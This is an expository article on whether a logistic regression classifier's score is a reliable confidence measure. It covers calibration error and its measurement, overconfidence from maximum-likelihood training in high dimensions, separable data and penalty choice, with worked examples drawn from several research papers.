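# Is the logistic score of a classifier a reliable measure of confidence?

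## The logistic score and three ways it could be reliable

Logistic regression is a statistical method that sorts cases into two classes and gives a probability for the answer. Doctors use it to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, and it can also filter spam. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) calls it by and large the most common model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model's output, the logistic score, is a number between 0 and 1, and people usually read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of "yes". That reading is sometimes right, depending on the training data, the training method and what "right" means, since a score can be reliable in one sense and badly unreliable in another.

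### From features to a score

The classifier starts from features, which are numbers that describe a case. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the intercept, which is the same for every case. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, score a short film review this way, with weights they made up for the purpose:

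| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.933 |
| Intercept | | | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | 0.833 |

The sum is the pre-activation, or logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, so the last step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, or sigmoid:

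σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here exp(−0.833) is about 0.435, so the score is 1/1.435, or about 0.70. The pre-activation is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.70 corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.3 is about 0.833.

The logistic function guarantees only that the score is between 0 and 1. Doubling every weight in the table, along with the intercept, would raise the review's score from 0.70 to 0.84, and halving them would lower it to 0.60. Neither change would alter the label of this or any other review, because the side of 0.5 a score falls on depends on the direction of the weights. Their overall size determines how extreme the score is, and much of what goes wrong with logistic scores comes from that size being too large or too small.

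Training is the process that finds the weights. For a training case with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and score ŷ, the logistic loss is

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

The loss is −log 0.70, about 0.36, if the film review is positive, and −log 0.30, about 1.2, if it is negative. The loss grows without limit as a score approaches the wrong end of the scale, so one very confident mistake can outweigh many mistakes with scores near 0.5. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average loss over the n training cases. These are the maximum-likelihood weights, which make the observed labels most probable. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight on feature j is (ŷ − y) times the value of that feature. One run of a training procedure produces one classifier, or learner.

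### Calibration, and the trouble with measuring it

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s, a fraction s of the cases with that score are positive. The calibration gap at s is s minus the fraction of those cases that are actually positive. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.9 for cases of which only 80% are positive. The gap is 0.1, and the classifier is overconfident. For scores above 0.5, a negative gap means underconfidence. The signs are reversed below 0.5, so a classifier that outputs 0.1 for cases of which 20% are positive has a gap of −0.1 and is overconfident that they are negative.

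A reliability diagram plots the frequency of positives against the score, and a calibrated classifier's curve lies on the diagonal. To summarize the diagram in one number, researchers mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between score and frequency over all cases, though some papers average squared gaps instead. Since almost no two cases have the same score, researchers usually group cases into bins by score, often 15 of equal width. They then average the absolute differences between each bin's mean score and its frequency of positives, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

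Binning distorts the measured calibration error in two opposite directions, which *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls binning bias and statistical bias. Binning bias arises when errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the cases in a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 score 0.65 and are positive 75% of the time, while the other half score 0.75 and are positive 65% of the time. Both averages are 0.70, so the bin shows no gap, although every score in it is off by 0.10. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. For an image classifier whose scores they had already corrected, they estimated an error of about 0.02 with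 15 bins and at least double that with finer bins.

Statistical bias has the opposite effect and raises the measured ECE. If a calibrated classifier gives ten cases a score of 0.7, the number of positives will often differ from seven, and the observed frequency will miss 0.7 by about 0.11 on average. ECE averages the absolute values of these misses, which can't cancel, so it comes out above zero even though the classifier is calibrated. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times with 200 cases each, and the binned ECE was systematically too large. In another of their simulations, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better than bins of equal width.

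The measured ECE therefore depends on the number of bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence in its exam answers changed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a result that no estimator of ECE can be accurate for every possible data distribution, however many cases there are. Their substitute uses no bins. It sorts the cases by score, subtracts each case's score from its label, and multiplies that error by the next case's error. If the classifier is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. The measure is close to the squared ECE if the gap between the score and the actual frequency of positive labels doesn't change sharply from one score to the next, which is a reasonable assumption for most classifiers.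 An ECE of 0.02 from a few hundred patients is very weak evidence that a classifier is or isn't calibrated.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every photograph in a collection of half dogs and half cats. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Conversely, doubling the weights in the film-review table changes calibration but not accuracy or ranking, because every label and the order of the scores stay the same. Researchers measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Any transformation that keeps scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is not evidence that 70% of cases scored 0.7 are positive.

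### Three different questions

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022) ask in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* how reliable the logistic score is as a measure of confidence. To study how much a case's score varies among learners, which calibration does not cover, they derive the joint density of two learners' scores. That makes at least three questions one could ask about a score of 0.7.

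- Do 70% of the cases with this score turn out positive? This is calibration.
- Is 0.7 close to the true probability for this particular case, meaning the probability of a positive label given all its features? The distance between the two is the pointwise error.
- Would another learner from the same training procedure also have output about 0.7? How much the score of a fixed case varies between such learners is the spread across learners.

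It is easy to slide from one to another, and a small invented population shows why one shouldn't. There are three groups of 100 people, and two learners score them:

| Group | True probability | Score from learner 1 | Score from learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Learner 1 outputs 0.5 for groups A and B, where 90 + 10 = 100 of the 200 people are positive, and 0.9 for group C, where 90 of 100 are positive. Learner 2 does the same with A and C swapped. Both are perfectly calibrated and have equal accuracy and AUC, but a person in group A gets 0.5 from learner 1 and 0.9 from learner 2. A simple training procedure that picks one yes-or-no feature at random and fits a logistic regression to it, with plenty of data, could produce learner 1 from a feature that marks group C and learner 2 from a feature that marks group A.

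In group B, the learners agree on 0.5, so the spread is zero, but both are wrong by 0.4. Agreement between learners is not evidence of a small pointwise error. Zero pointwise error is the strongest of the three properties, because if it holds for every case and every learner, the learners must also be calibrated and agree with each other.

Pointwise error is the hardest of the three to check, because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has outside a simulation. Checking calibration requires scores and labels, and checking spread requires a second training run but no labels. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer classifier that outputs 0.6 for everyone in a group, although all the people in one subgroup have cancer and only 20% of those in the other do. The paper calls the loss from treating such people alike the grouping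 loss, and estimates a lower bound on it by splitting the cases that share a score into regions of the feature space and comparing the frequency of positives between regions. If the frequencies differ, the score cannot be the true probability for everyone, but a finer split might still reveal a difference if they don't.

Their accounting also splits the popular Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label, into three parts: a calibration loss, the grouping loss, and an irreducible loss that would remain even if every score equalled the true probability. For each learner in the table, these are 0, about 0.107 and 0.09, for a total of about 0.197. The calibration and grouping losses add up to the mean squared pointwise error. A classifier can therefore get a lower Brier score by separating the groups better, even if its calibration stays the same or gets worse.

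The irreducible part of the uncertainty is label noise. If a person's true probability is 0.5, the label is a coin toss given the features, and more training data will not change that. Uncertainty can also come from limited data. The true probability may be 0.9, but the training set was too small to estimate the weights precisely, and more data would help. Many authors call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. A score of 0.5 does not distinguish them. In principle, the spread across learners captures some epistemic uncertainty, but not all of it, as group B shows.

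### Why people expect the score to be calibrated

According to the chapter *Probability calibration* in the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, logistic regression is more likely than other methods to give well-calibrated output by itself. Two good arguments support this claim, one about the training set and one about large samples.

At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to every weight is zero. The intercept acts as a weight on a feature that always equals 1, so for the intercept this means the errors ŷ − y add up to zero over the training set. The mean score on the training set therefore equals the observed frequency of positives. For example, if 30% of the training cases are positive, the mean score is 0.30. Statisticians call this the balance property. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that it also holds within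 categories. If a feature marks smokers with a 1 and others with a 0, the mean score among smokers in the training set equals the frequency of positives among them.

The balance property is attractive because it needs no assumption about how the data arose. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, stresses that the theorem concerns only the fitting procedure, so it holds even if the logistic model is wrong. But it does need an intercept, the logistic loss (or another loss matched in the same way to its output function), and a training run that reaches the minimum. Any penalty, a term in the loss that discourages large weights, must not apply to the intercept, and even a penalty on only the other weights breaks the balance within categories. Most importantly, the property concerns only the training set.

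On new cases the mean score can be wrong, and even when it is right, the scores at individual levels can be wrong. If half the new patients score 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while the actual frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, the mean score of 0.5 matches the overall frequency, but the classifier is badly overconfident. This pattern cannot appear in the training data, because the same zero-slope conditions imply that the errors, each multiplied by the case's pre-activation, also add up to zero. That would be impossible if the classifier were overconfident at every level of the score on its own training set. A reliability diagram drawn from the training cases will therefore make the classifier look more reliable than it is on new cases.

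The large-sample argument is more ambitious, because it delivers the true probabilities. Let w\* be the true weights and ŵ the fitted ones. Sur and Candès recall the textbook result: with the number of weights d fixed and n growing, ŵ converges to w\*, with random errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The score of each case then converges to its true probability, and miscalibration, pointwise error and spread all vanish together. What remains at finite n has no preferred direction to a first approximation; Bai and colleagues note that the calibration gap at a given score is then about as likely to be positive as negative. The argument rests on these conditions:

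- The model is correct, meaning that the log odds of a positive label really are a weighted sum of the features. Otherwise the weights settle on the best available approximation, and learners come to agree on scores that are wrong.
- The number of weights stays fixed, so the number of training cases per weight grows without limit.
- The loss has a minimum and training reaches it. On separable data, which some linear classifier labels without any error, there is no minimum: larger weights always lower the loss a little further, and the scores drift towards 0 and 1.
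- There is no penalty, or its influence fades as the data grow.
- The training cases are independent draws from the same population as the new cases.

The fixed number of weights is the easiest of these to overlook, because textbooks advise that five or ten training cases per weight are reasonably safe. Theorists study problems with many cases and many weights using the proportional limit, in which n and d grow together and the number of cases per weight stays fixed. The errors in ŵ then do not vanish as cases are added, but their overall effect becomes predictable enough to calculate exactly. In a simulation by Sur and Candès with 4,000 cases and 800 weights, or five cases per weight, the fitted weights were on average about 1.5 times their true size. Inflation of that size would turn the film review's 0.70 into 0.78.

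## Why one classifier trained without a penalty is overconfident

Inflated weights push scores towards 0 and 1, so a classifier that has them should be overconfident on new cases. Most people used to blame overconfidence on models with more weights than training cases, such as large neural networks, because these can memorise their training set. Bai and colleagues mention an image classifier whose answers had an average score of 87%, although only 72% of them were right. They then proved that memorisation isn't needed. Logistic regression with plenty of data is overconfident too, even under conditions that favour it about as much as conditions can:

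- The features of each case are independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- A case x has a positive label with probability σ(w\*·x), where w\*·x is the sum of its features multiplied by the true weights. The logistic model is therefore exactly right.
- There are more training cases than weights, possibly many times more.
- Training finds the minimum of the logistic loss, without a penalty. There is no intercept, and the model doesn't need one, since positive and negative labels are equally common.

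### A formula for the gap

Calibration here depends on only two properties of the fitted weights ŵ, their norm ‖ŵ‖ and their angle θ to the true weights w\*. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With standard normal features, it equals the standard deviation of the pre-activation across cases. For example, if ‖w\*‖ is 2, about two thirds of cases have a true pre-activation between −2 and 2, and so a true probability between 0.12 and 0.88. The cosine of θ is the correlation between the fitted and true pre-activations, and equals 1 when ŵ and w\* point in the same direction.

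All cases with score s have the same fitted pre-activation, z = σ⁻¹(s), the log odds of s. How many of them are positive depends on the distribution of their true pre-activations.

Split the features of such a case into a part along the direction of ŵ and a part at right angles to it. The score depends only on the part along ŵ, which must equal z/‖ŵ‖. With standard normal features the two parts are independent, so the score gives no information about the part at right angles. Now split w\* in the same way. It has length ‖w\*‖ cos θ along ŵ and length ‖w\*‖ sin θ at right angles to it. Multiplying the matching parts and adding them up gives

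w\*·x = (‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · z + ‖w\*‖ · sin θ · Z

where Z is a standard normal random number. Among cases with the same score, then, the true pre-activation is normal. Its mean depends on the ratio of the norms and on the angle, and its standard deviation is ‖w\*‖ sin θ. The frequency of positives is the average of σ over this distribution, so the calibration gap is

gap(s) = s − E[σ((‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(s) + ‖w\*‖ · sin θ · Z)]

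where E stands for the average over Z. The formula is exact for any ŵ and any number of weights, provided the features are normal and the case is new.

An invented example shows the size of each effect. Let ‖w\*‖ be 2, ‖ŵ‖ be 3 and cos θ be 0.8. Cases with a score of 0.90 have a fitted pre-activation of log 9, or about 2.197.

| Errors included so far | True pre-activation | Frequency of positives |
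|---|---|---|
| None | 2.197 | 0.90 |
| Norm of 3 instead of 2 | 1.465 | 0.81 |
| Lower mean because of the angle | 1.172 | 0.76 |
| Spread around that mean because of the angle | 1.172 on average, standard deviation 1.2 | 0.71 |

The inflated norm accounts for roughly half of the gap of about 0.19. The wrong direction is just as harmful by itself. If training had found the right norm of 2 but the same wrong direction, only 80% of the cases scored 0.90 would be positive. A wrong direction acts like measurement error. The fitted pre-activation is partly signal and partly noise, and the most extreme values tend to be extreme partly because of the noise, so the true pre-activations for those cases tend to be less extreme.

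Shrinking the weights to their true size is therefore not enough. Some corrections account for the angle. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proposes one and calls the uncorrected score "grossly mis-calibrated" when n/d stays fixed.

The example also has a large pointwise error. About one in six of the cases scored 0.90 are more likely to be negative than positive, because their true pre-activation is below zero. Changing 0.90 to 0.71 would calibrate the group but still give every case in it the same score.

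### Why the norm and the angle are predictable

The formula would say little about logistic regression in general if every training set gave a very different norm and angle. With many weights they barely vary. Sur and Candès showed this for the proportional limit, and Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, made the geometry behind it explicit. Write the fitted weights as

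ŵ = α w\* + e

where α is a number and e is an error at right angles to w\*. Rotating the features around w\* changes neither their distribution nor the probabilities of the labels, so no direction of e is more likely than another. This much is exact for every n and d. The length of e, call it r, comes from adding up d − 1 squared errors, and when d is large such a sum varies little relative to its size. The factor α settles down as well. Individual weights remain noisy, but the norm and the angle depend only on α and r:

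‖ŵ‖ = √(α²‖w\*‖² + r²) and cos θ = α‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖

The limits of α and r depend only on d/n and ‖w\*‖. They solve a system of three equations whose third unknown doesn't appear in the gap formula. The system has no closed-form solution, but it can be solved numerically. Sur and Candès give solutions for ‖w\*‖ = √5 (about 2.24), where 95% of cases have true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989. The first two rows of this table are their values, with r rescaled to features of variance 1, and the other rows are calculated from the formulas above.

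| | 10 cases per weight (d/n = 0.1) | 5 cases per weight (d/n = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| r | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| ‖ŵ‖/‖w\*‖ | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| cos θ | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Frequency of positives at score 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Frequency of positives at score 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The last row is the most worrying. A score of 0.99 implies that 1 case in 100 will be negative, but with five cases per weight, about 15 in 100 are. Five cases per weight is reasonably safe by the textbook rule.

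These values are limits for infinitely large problems, but results for moderately sized problems come close to them. Sur and Candès simulated 68,000 training sets at each of three sizes, with ten cases per weight. The average α was 1.1703 with 200 weights, 1.1687 with 400 and 1.1681 with 800, compared with a theoretical limit of 1.1678.

Noise adds an error at right angles to w\*, and it also stretches the part of ŵ that points the right way. A rough explanation for the stretching is that larger weights in a logistic model represent less noise in the labels. When there are many features, some match the training labels by chance. Training uses these accidental patterns along with the real ones, and they appear to explain part of the label noise in the training set. Because less noise seems to remain, larger weights on the real patterns also fit the training set better. The accidental patterns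 don't help on new cases, but the weights are still large, so the classifier is overconfident.

### The gap is positive and shrinks like d/n

Bai and colleagues put the limiting norm and angle into the gap formula. They fix ‖w\*‖ and a score s between 0.5 and 1, and take the proportional limit, in which d/n approaches a constant κ. If κ is below a threshold that depends on ‖w\*‖, the gap converges with probability 1 to a positive number. For small κ this number is approximately C(s) · κ, where C(s) is positive and doesn't depend on κ. The same holds for scores below 0.5, with the signs reversed. The classifier is therefore overconfident at scores on both sides of 0.5, and when κ is small, the overconfidence is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training cases per weight.

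The constant has two terms:

C(s) = A · z · σ′(z) − (B/2) · σ″(z), with z = σ⁻¹(s)

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve and σ″ is the rate at which that slope changes. A and B are positive numbers that depend on ‖w\*‖. The first term comes from the mean of the true pre-activation, which is closer to zero than the fitted pre-activation. The second comes from the spread around that mean. For ‖w\*‖ = 1, A is about 5.9 and B about 4.8. At a score of 0.90, the terms are about 1.16 and 0.17, so the gap is roughly 1.3 times d/n, and most of it comes from the mean. The gap is about 0.013 with 100 cases per weight and 0.07 with 20.

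The ECE is also proportional to d/n, and is slightly less than d/n when ‖w\*‖ = 1. Earlier theory guaranteed only that the ECE was at most of order √(d/n), which is ten times d/n when d/n is 0.01, and did not determine the sign of the gap. Simulations by Roelofs and colleagues suggest that detecting an ECE of 0.01 would require a very large test set.

The gap is roughly proportional to d/n only when d/n is small. In the table above, going from ten cases per weight to five more than doubles the gap at 0.90, from about 0.09 to 0.21. The direction of the gap is more robust than this proportionality. For the logistic curve, the gap formula gives a positive gap whenever α is at least 1, and Zhao and colleagues give α as greater than 1 wherever the loss has a minimum in the limit. When there are too many weights for the strength of the signal, the data become separable and the overconfidence gets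 worse.

The theorem covers only training without a penalty. According to Bai and colleagues, a penalty will generally reduce the gap if it shrinks the norm without worsening the direction too much. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) works out the penalty's effect exactly in a closely related model.

### With few weights the gap can have either sign

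The theorem is consistent with the textbook result that, for fixed d, the gap is about as likely to be negative as positive. The gap has a systematic part of order d/n and a random part of order 1/√n. When d is fixed, the systematic part shrinks faster as n grows, so only the random part matters for large n. In the proportional limit, the systematic part remains because d/n stays constant, while the random part still shrinks to zero.

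For ‖w\*‖ = 1 and a score of 0.90, the systematic part is about 1.3 d/n, and the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. A classifier with 5 weights and 500 training cases and one with 100 weights and 10,000 cases both have 100 cases per weight, so both have a systematic gap of roughly 0.01. The random part has a standard deviation of 0.023 for the small classifier and 0.005 for the large one. The small classifier would therefore be underconfident at 0.90 for about three training sets in ten, and the large one for almost none.

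The systematic part becomes as large as the random part when d reaches about 0.4√n, which is only 40 weights for 10,000 cases. Because this threshold grows with √n rather than n, the number of cases per weight isn't enough to determine which theory applies. The textbook theory applies to a medical risk score with a handful of features and thousands of patients, which is well below the threshold, but usually not to a classifier with hundreds of features.

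Recent theory for finite n supports this division. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, studied the error in ‖ŵ‖ under the same assumptions, for true norms R of at least 1. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

√(R³/n) + R²d/n

No method of estimation can avoid the first term. The second appears to be a bias specific to maximum likelihood, since they constructed another estimator that doesn't have it. They also derived the excess of ‖ŵ‖ over R for small d/n:

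‖ŵ‖ − R ≈ (d/n) / (2R · E[Z²σ′(RZ)])

With R = 1, the relative excess in the norm is about 3.5 d/n, so the norm is roughly 17% too large with 20 cases per weight. Simulations with R = 5 ranged from 4,000 cases and 166 weights to 64,000 cases and 1,156 weights, and the average excess over 100 training sets stayed close to the prediction throughout. At finite n, the bias has been proved to be no larger than this in order of magnitude, but a matching lower bound has not been proved.

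A stronger signal (larger R) reduces one cause of overconfidence, the error in direction, which is of order √(d/(nR)), but increases the other, the error in the norm. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, attribute this to nearly deterministic labels, which make it easier to see which side of the boundary a case belongs on but harder to tell a steep curve from a very steep one.

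### The shape of the curve

Bai and colleagues also asked whether overconfidence comes from maximum likelihood itself or from the logistic function. They replaced the logistic function with other activation functions, which are increasing curves that turn a pre-activation into a probability. They used the same curve to generate the labels and compute the scores, and changed the loss to match it, so the model was still exactly right.

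The expression for C(s) keeps its form, and A is positive for every such curve that is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing. This is because the slope σ′ is positive, which makes the average of (Z² + 1)σ′(‖w\*‖Z) positive. The mean of the true pre-activation is thus always closer to zero than the fitted one when d/n is small. This pushes towards overconfidence, and only the bend of the curve can counteract it.

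Where a curve is concave, meaning that its slope is falling, spreading out the pre-activation lowers the average probability, because moving up by 1 adds less than moving down by 1 takes away. The logistic curve is concave at every positive pre-activation, so the spread adds to the overconfidence at every score above 0.5. Where a curve is convex, meaning that its slope is rising, the spread raises the average probability. If the curve bends strongly enough, this increase can outweigh the effect of the mean.

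Bai and colleagues constructed a curve for which it does:

½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π

with the value 0 below that range and 1 above it. The curve is flat at z = 0 and gets steeper until z = π. For ‖w\*‖ = 1 and small d/n, they proved that the resulting classifier is underconfident at scores from 0.50 to about 0.511. (Strictly, the proof is for a slightly smoothed version, because the original is flat at zero and has corners in its second derivative.)

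Both the range and the underconfidence within it are tiny. An increasing curve that levels off at 1 must become concave somewhere, so it can't produce underconfidence at every score above 0.5. The example shows that maximum likelihood doesn't always cause overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect underconfidence from ordinary logistic regression.

### Simulations and photographs

To test the theory at a realistic size, Bai and colleagues simulated training sets with d = 100 and ‖w\*‖ = 1. They generated five sets each of 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 cases, so d/n ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. The logistic classifier was overconfident at all four sizes, and more so with fewer cases. The average curves were almost identical to the theoretical ones. With the specially constructed activation, the classifier was slightly underconfident between 0.50 and 0.51, as the theory predicted.

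This is good evidence that 100 weights are enough for the limiting theory to apply, and that the result isn't confined to very small d/n. It isn't evidence about real data, because the simulated features were normal. The researchers measured the norm and angle of each ŵ and put them into the gap formula instead of labelling new cases. That removes the noise of a finite test set, but it means the simulations can't reveal a failure of the formula.

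Their other experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They took five of the categories, with 25,000 training images and 5,000 test images, and fitted multi-class logistic regression to the 3,072 pixel values in each image, which gave about eight training images per pixel value. The classifier was overconfident on the test images, particularly at high scores.

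With real labels, though, the overconfidence might come from the model being wrong, since the log odds of "cat" need not be a weighted sum of pixels. So they drew a new random label for each image from the fitted classifier's probabilities and trained a second classifier on the new labels. The images were still real photographs, but now the model was exactly right. The second classifier was even more overconfident than the first. When they repeated the experiment with all ten categories, the classifiers were overconfident with both kinds of label.

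The test is well designed because the generated labels separate the effect of non-normal features from that of a wrong model. However, it uses only one collection of images, and the theory covers only two classes. The real labels also led to less overconfidence than the generated ones, which remains unexplained.

### What the normal features leave unproved

The proof uses the assumption of normally distributed features twice. First, the assumption makes the component of a case perpendicular to ŵ independent of the case's score, which gives the gap formula. Second, it determines the limits of the norm and the angle.

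The gap formula does not require the features to be independent. Zhao and colleagues point out that mixing correlated normal features linearly can make them independent, as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the same scores before and after the mixing. The formula therefore still holds if one replaces the norms with the standard deviations of the pre-activations, and the cosine with the correlation between them.

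Non-normal features are harder to analyze, but many of them should give similar results, because a weighted sum of many features tends to be close to normal even when each feature is not. Sur and Candès simulated features that imitate genetic data, where each one counts the copies of a gene variant and so can only be 0, 1 or 2. With five cases per weight, the theoretical α of 1.50 still described the inflation correctly. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, non-normal features lead to the same errors as normal ones with the same covariances. The errors match because training finds weights for which the weighted sum of the features is nearly normal.

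The true pre-activation can be far from normal if a few features dominate. For example, if every feature is either −1 or 1 and w\* puts all its weight on one of them, the pre-activation has only two possible values. Chardon and colleagues studied features of this kind and found that the behaviour of logistic regression depends strongly on the direction of w\*. For some directions it resembles the normal case even when ‖w\*‖ is as large as about √d, and for others only when ‖w\*‖ stays below a constant. They describe normal features as the most favourable case, which suggests that the theory is more likely to understate the errors in ŵ than to exaggerate them. But that remark concerns the existence and average loss of the fitted classifier, and neither determines whether the classifier is overconfident at a particular score. For yes-or-no symptoms, word counts or pixels, there is good reason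 to expect overconfidence at every score above 0.5, but it has not been proved.

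## How penalties, early stopping and a wrong model change the score

Bai and colleagues proved that classifiers are overconfident when they reach the minimum of an unpenalised loss and the labels follow the logistic curve exactly. In practice, the loss may have no minimum, most people add a penalty, many stop training early, and real labels rarely follow a logistic curve exactly. Some of these differences make overconfidence much worse, and others cause underconfidence instead.

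### Separable data

Suppose some weights put every training case on the right side of the boundary, with a pre-activation at least 1 away from zero. The loss on each case is then at most 0.31. Doubling the weights lowers this bound to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.00005. Larger weights keep lowering the bound towards zero, so the loss has no minimum on separable data.

Training data can be separable even when the labels are very noisy. If there are at least as many weights as training cases, and no case's features are an exact linear combination of the others', some linear classifier fits any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and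 colleagues, 2025) describes how, on separable data, the norm of the weights grows without limit while their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Software stops after some number of steps, so the scores it returns on such data depend on the stopping rule.

Clarté and colleagues calculated where data become separable in the proportional limit. Their features are normally distributed, and a label is positive when w\*·x + τξ is above zero, where ξ is standard normal noise and τ sets the noise level. When the features are rescaled to variance 1, the true weights have norm 1. The true probability of a positive label is Φ(w\*·x/τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, also called the probit curve. This curve looks much like the logistic curve but approaches 0 and 1 faster.

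At τ = 2, about two thirds of cases have true probabilities between 0.31 and 0.69. The training data are separable when there are fewer than about 2.4 cases per weight. Below that point, the unpenalised classifier has a calibration gap of 0.25 at a score of 0.75, so only half the cases with that score are positive. Its weights are so large that only cases almost exactly on the boundary get a score as moderate as 0.75, and lying on the boundary is no evidence for either label.

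Hardly any cases lie there, though. Nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, which makes the ECE equal to the error rate. Even the true weights mislabel 35.2% of cases at this noise level, so the ECE is at least 0.35.

### Three probabilities for the same case

With enough cases per weight the loss has a minimum again, and the question is how far the scores are from the best one could do. Clarté and colleagues compare three probabilities for the same new case:

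- The true probability, which requires the true weights.
- The Bayes-optimal probability, which is the best anyone could calculate from the training data. It averages Φ(w·x/τ) over all possible weights w, giving more influence to weights that fit the training labels well.
- The logistic score.

The Bayes-optimal probability is useful as a benchmark but not as a practical alternative, because computing it requires knowing the noise level and the distribution of the true weights. It also requires averaging over all possible weights, which normally takes a lot of computation, but in this model generalized approximate message passing does this accurately when d is large. The result is also a linear score. The algorithm averages the plausible weights, uses that average to compute the pre-activation, and passes it through a probit curve that is flatter than the true one to allow for the remaining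 error in the weights.

Clarté and colleagues derived the joint distribution of all three probabilities, which gives the calibration gap of the logistic score. As in the norm-and-angle formula for logistic labels, only the norm ‖ŵ‖ and the angle θ between ŵ and w\* matter:

gap(s) = s − Φ( cos θ · σ⁻¹(s) / (‖ŵ‖ · √(τ² + sin² θ)) )

The average over the random number Z disappears because averaging a probit curve over a normal distribution gives a flatter probit curve. In the separable case, ‖ŵ‖ grows without limit, so the argument of Φ goes to zero and the gap at s goes to s − 0.5.

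The Bayes-optimal probability has no gap at any level. It is the probability of a positive label given the features and the training data, so among all cases where it equals 0.75, the true probabilities must average 0.75. The logistic score has the same gap from the true probabilities as from the Bayes-optimal ones.

At ten cases per weight and τ = 0.5, the unpenalised logistic classifier mislabelled 17.4% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the Bayes-optimal one and 14.8% for the true weights. As a way of choosing labels, then, logistic regression was almost perfect for the amount of data. Its scores were overconfident all the same. An accuracy close to the best achievable is no reason to trust the size of a score, because the error rate depends only on the angle:

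error rate = arccos( cos θ / √(1 + τ²) ) / π

### What remains after calibration

Replacing each score with the actual frequency of positives among cases with that score is "only a very partial fix", as Clarté and colleagues put it, because the true probabilities of those cases still vary widely.

The angle θ determines how widely the true probabilities vary among cases with the same corrected score. An error rate of 17.4% implies that cos θ is about 0.955. Among cases with a corrected score of 0.75, about one in six then has a true probability below 0.58, and another one in six has a true probability above 0.92. This variation is the grouping loss of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, which one can calculate in this model.

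The Bayes-optimal probabilities of those cases vary much less, and most are within a few hundredths of 0.75. The variance of the true probability at a fixed score is the variance of the Bayes-optimal probability at that score plus the average uncertainty that remains given the training data. A better method could remove only the first term, which is tiny here. Nearly all the pointwise error left after calibration comes from having ten cases per weight, and only more data or outside knowledge about the weights would reduce it.

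### Choosing the strength of a penalty

With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the loss has a minimum even on separable data. As λ increases, the norm of the weights shrinks and overconfidence turns into underconfidence. An extremely strong penalty pushes all weights close to zero. A case then needs very unusual features to score 0.9 and is almost certainly positive, so the gap at that score approaches −0.1.

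The gap is zero somewhere in between. Clarté and colleagues found that, with five cases per weight, the λ that closes the gap depends only mildly on the score, so one well-chosen penalty can nearly calibrate the whole scale. It is hard to find that penalty without knowing the true probabilities. People usually try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on held-out data. The two obvious criteria for "best" are the error rate and the logistic loss.

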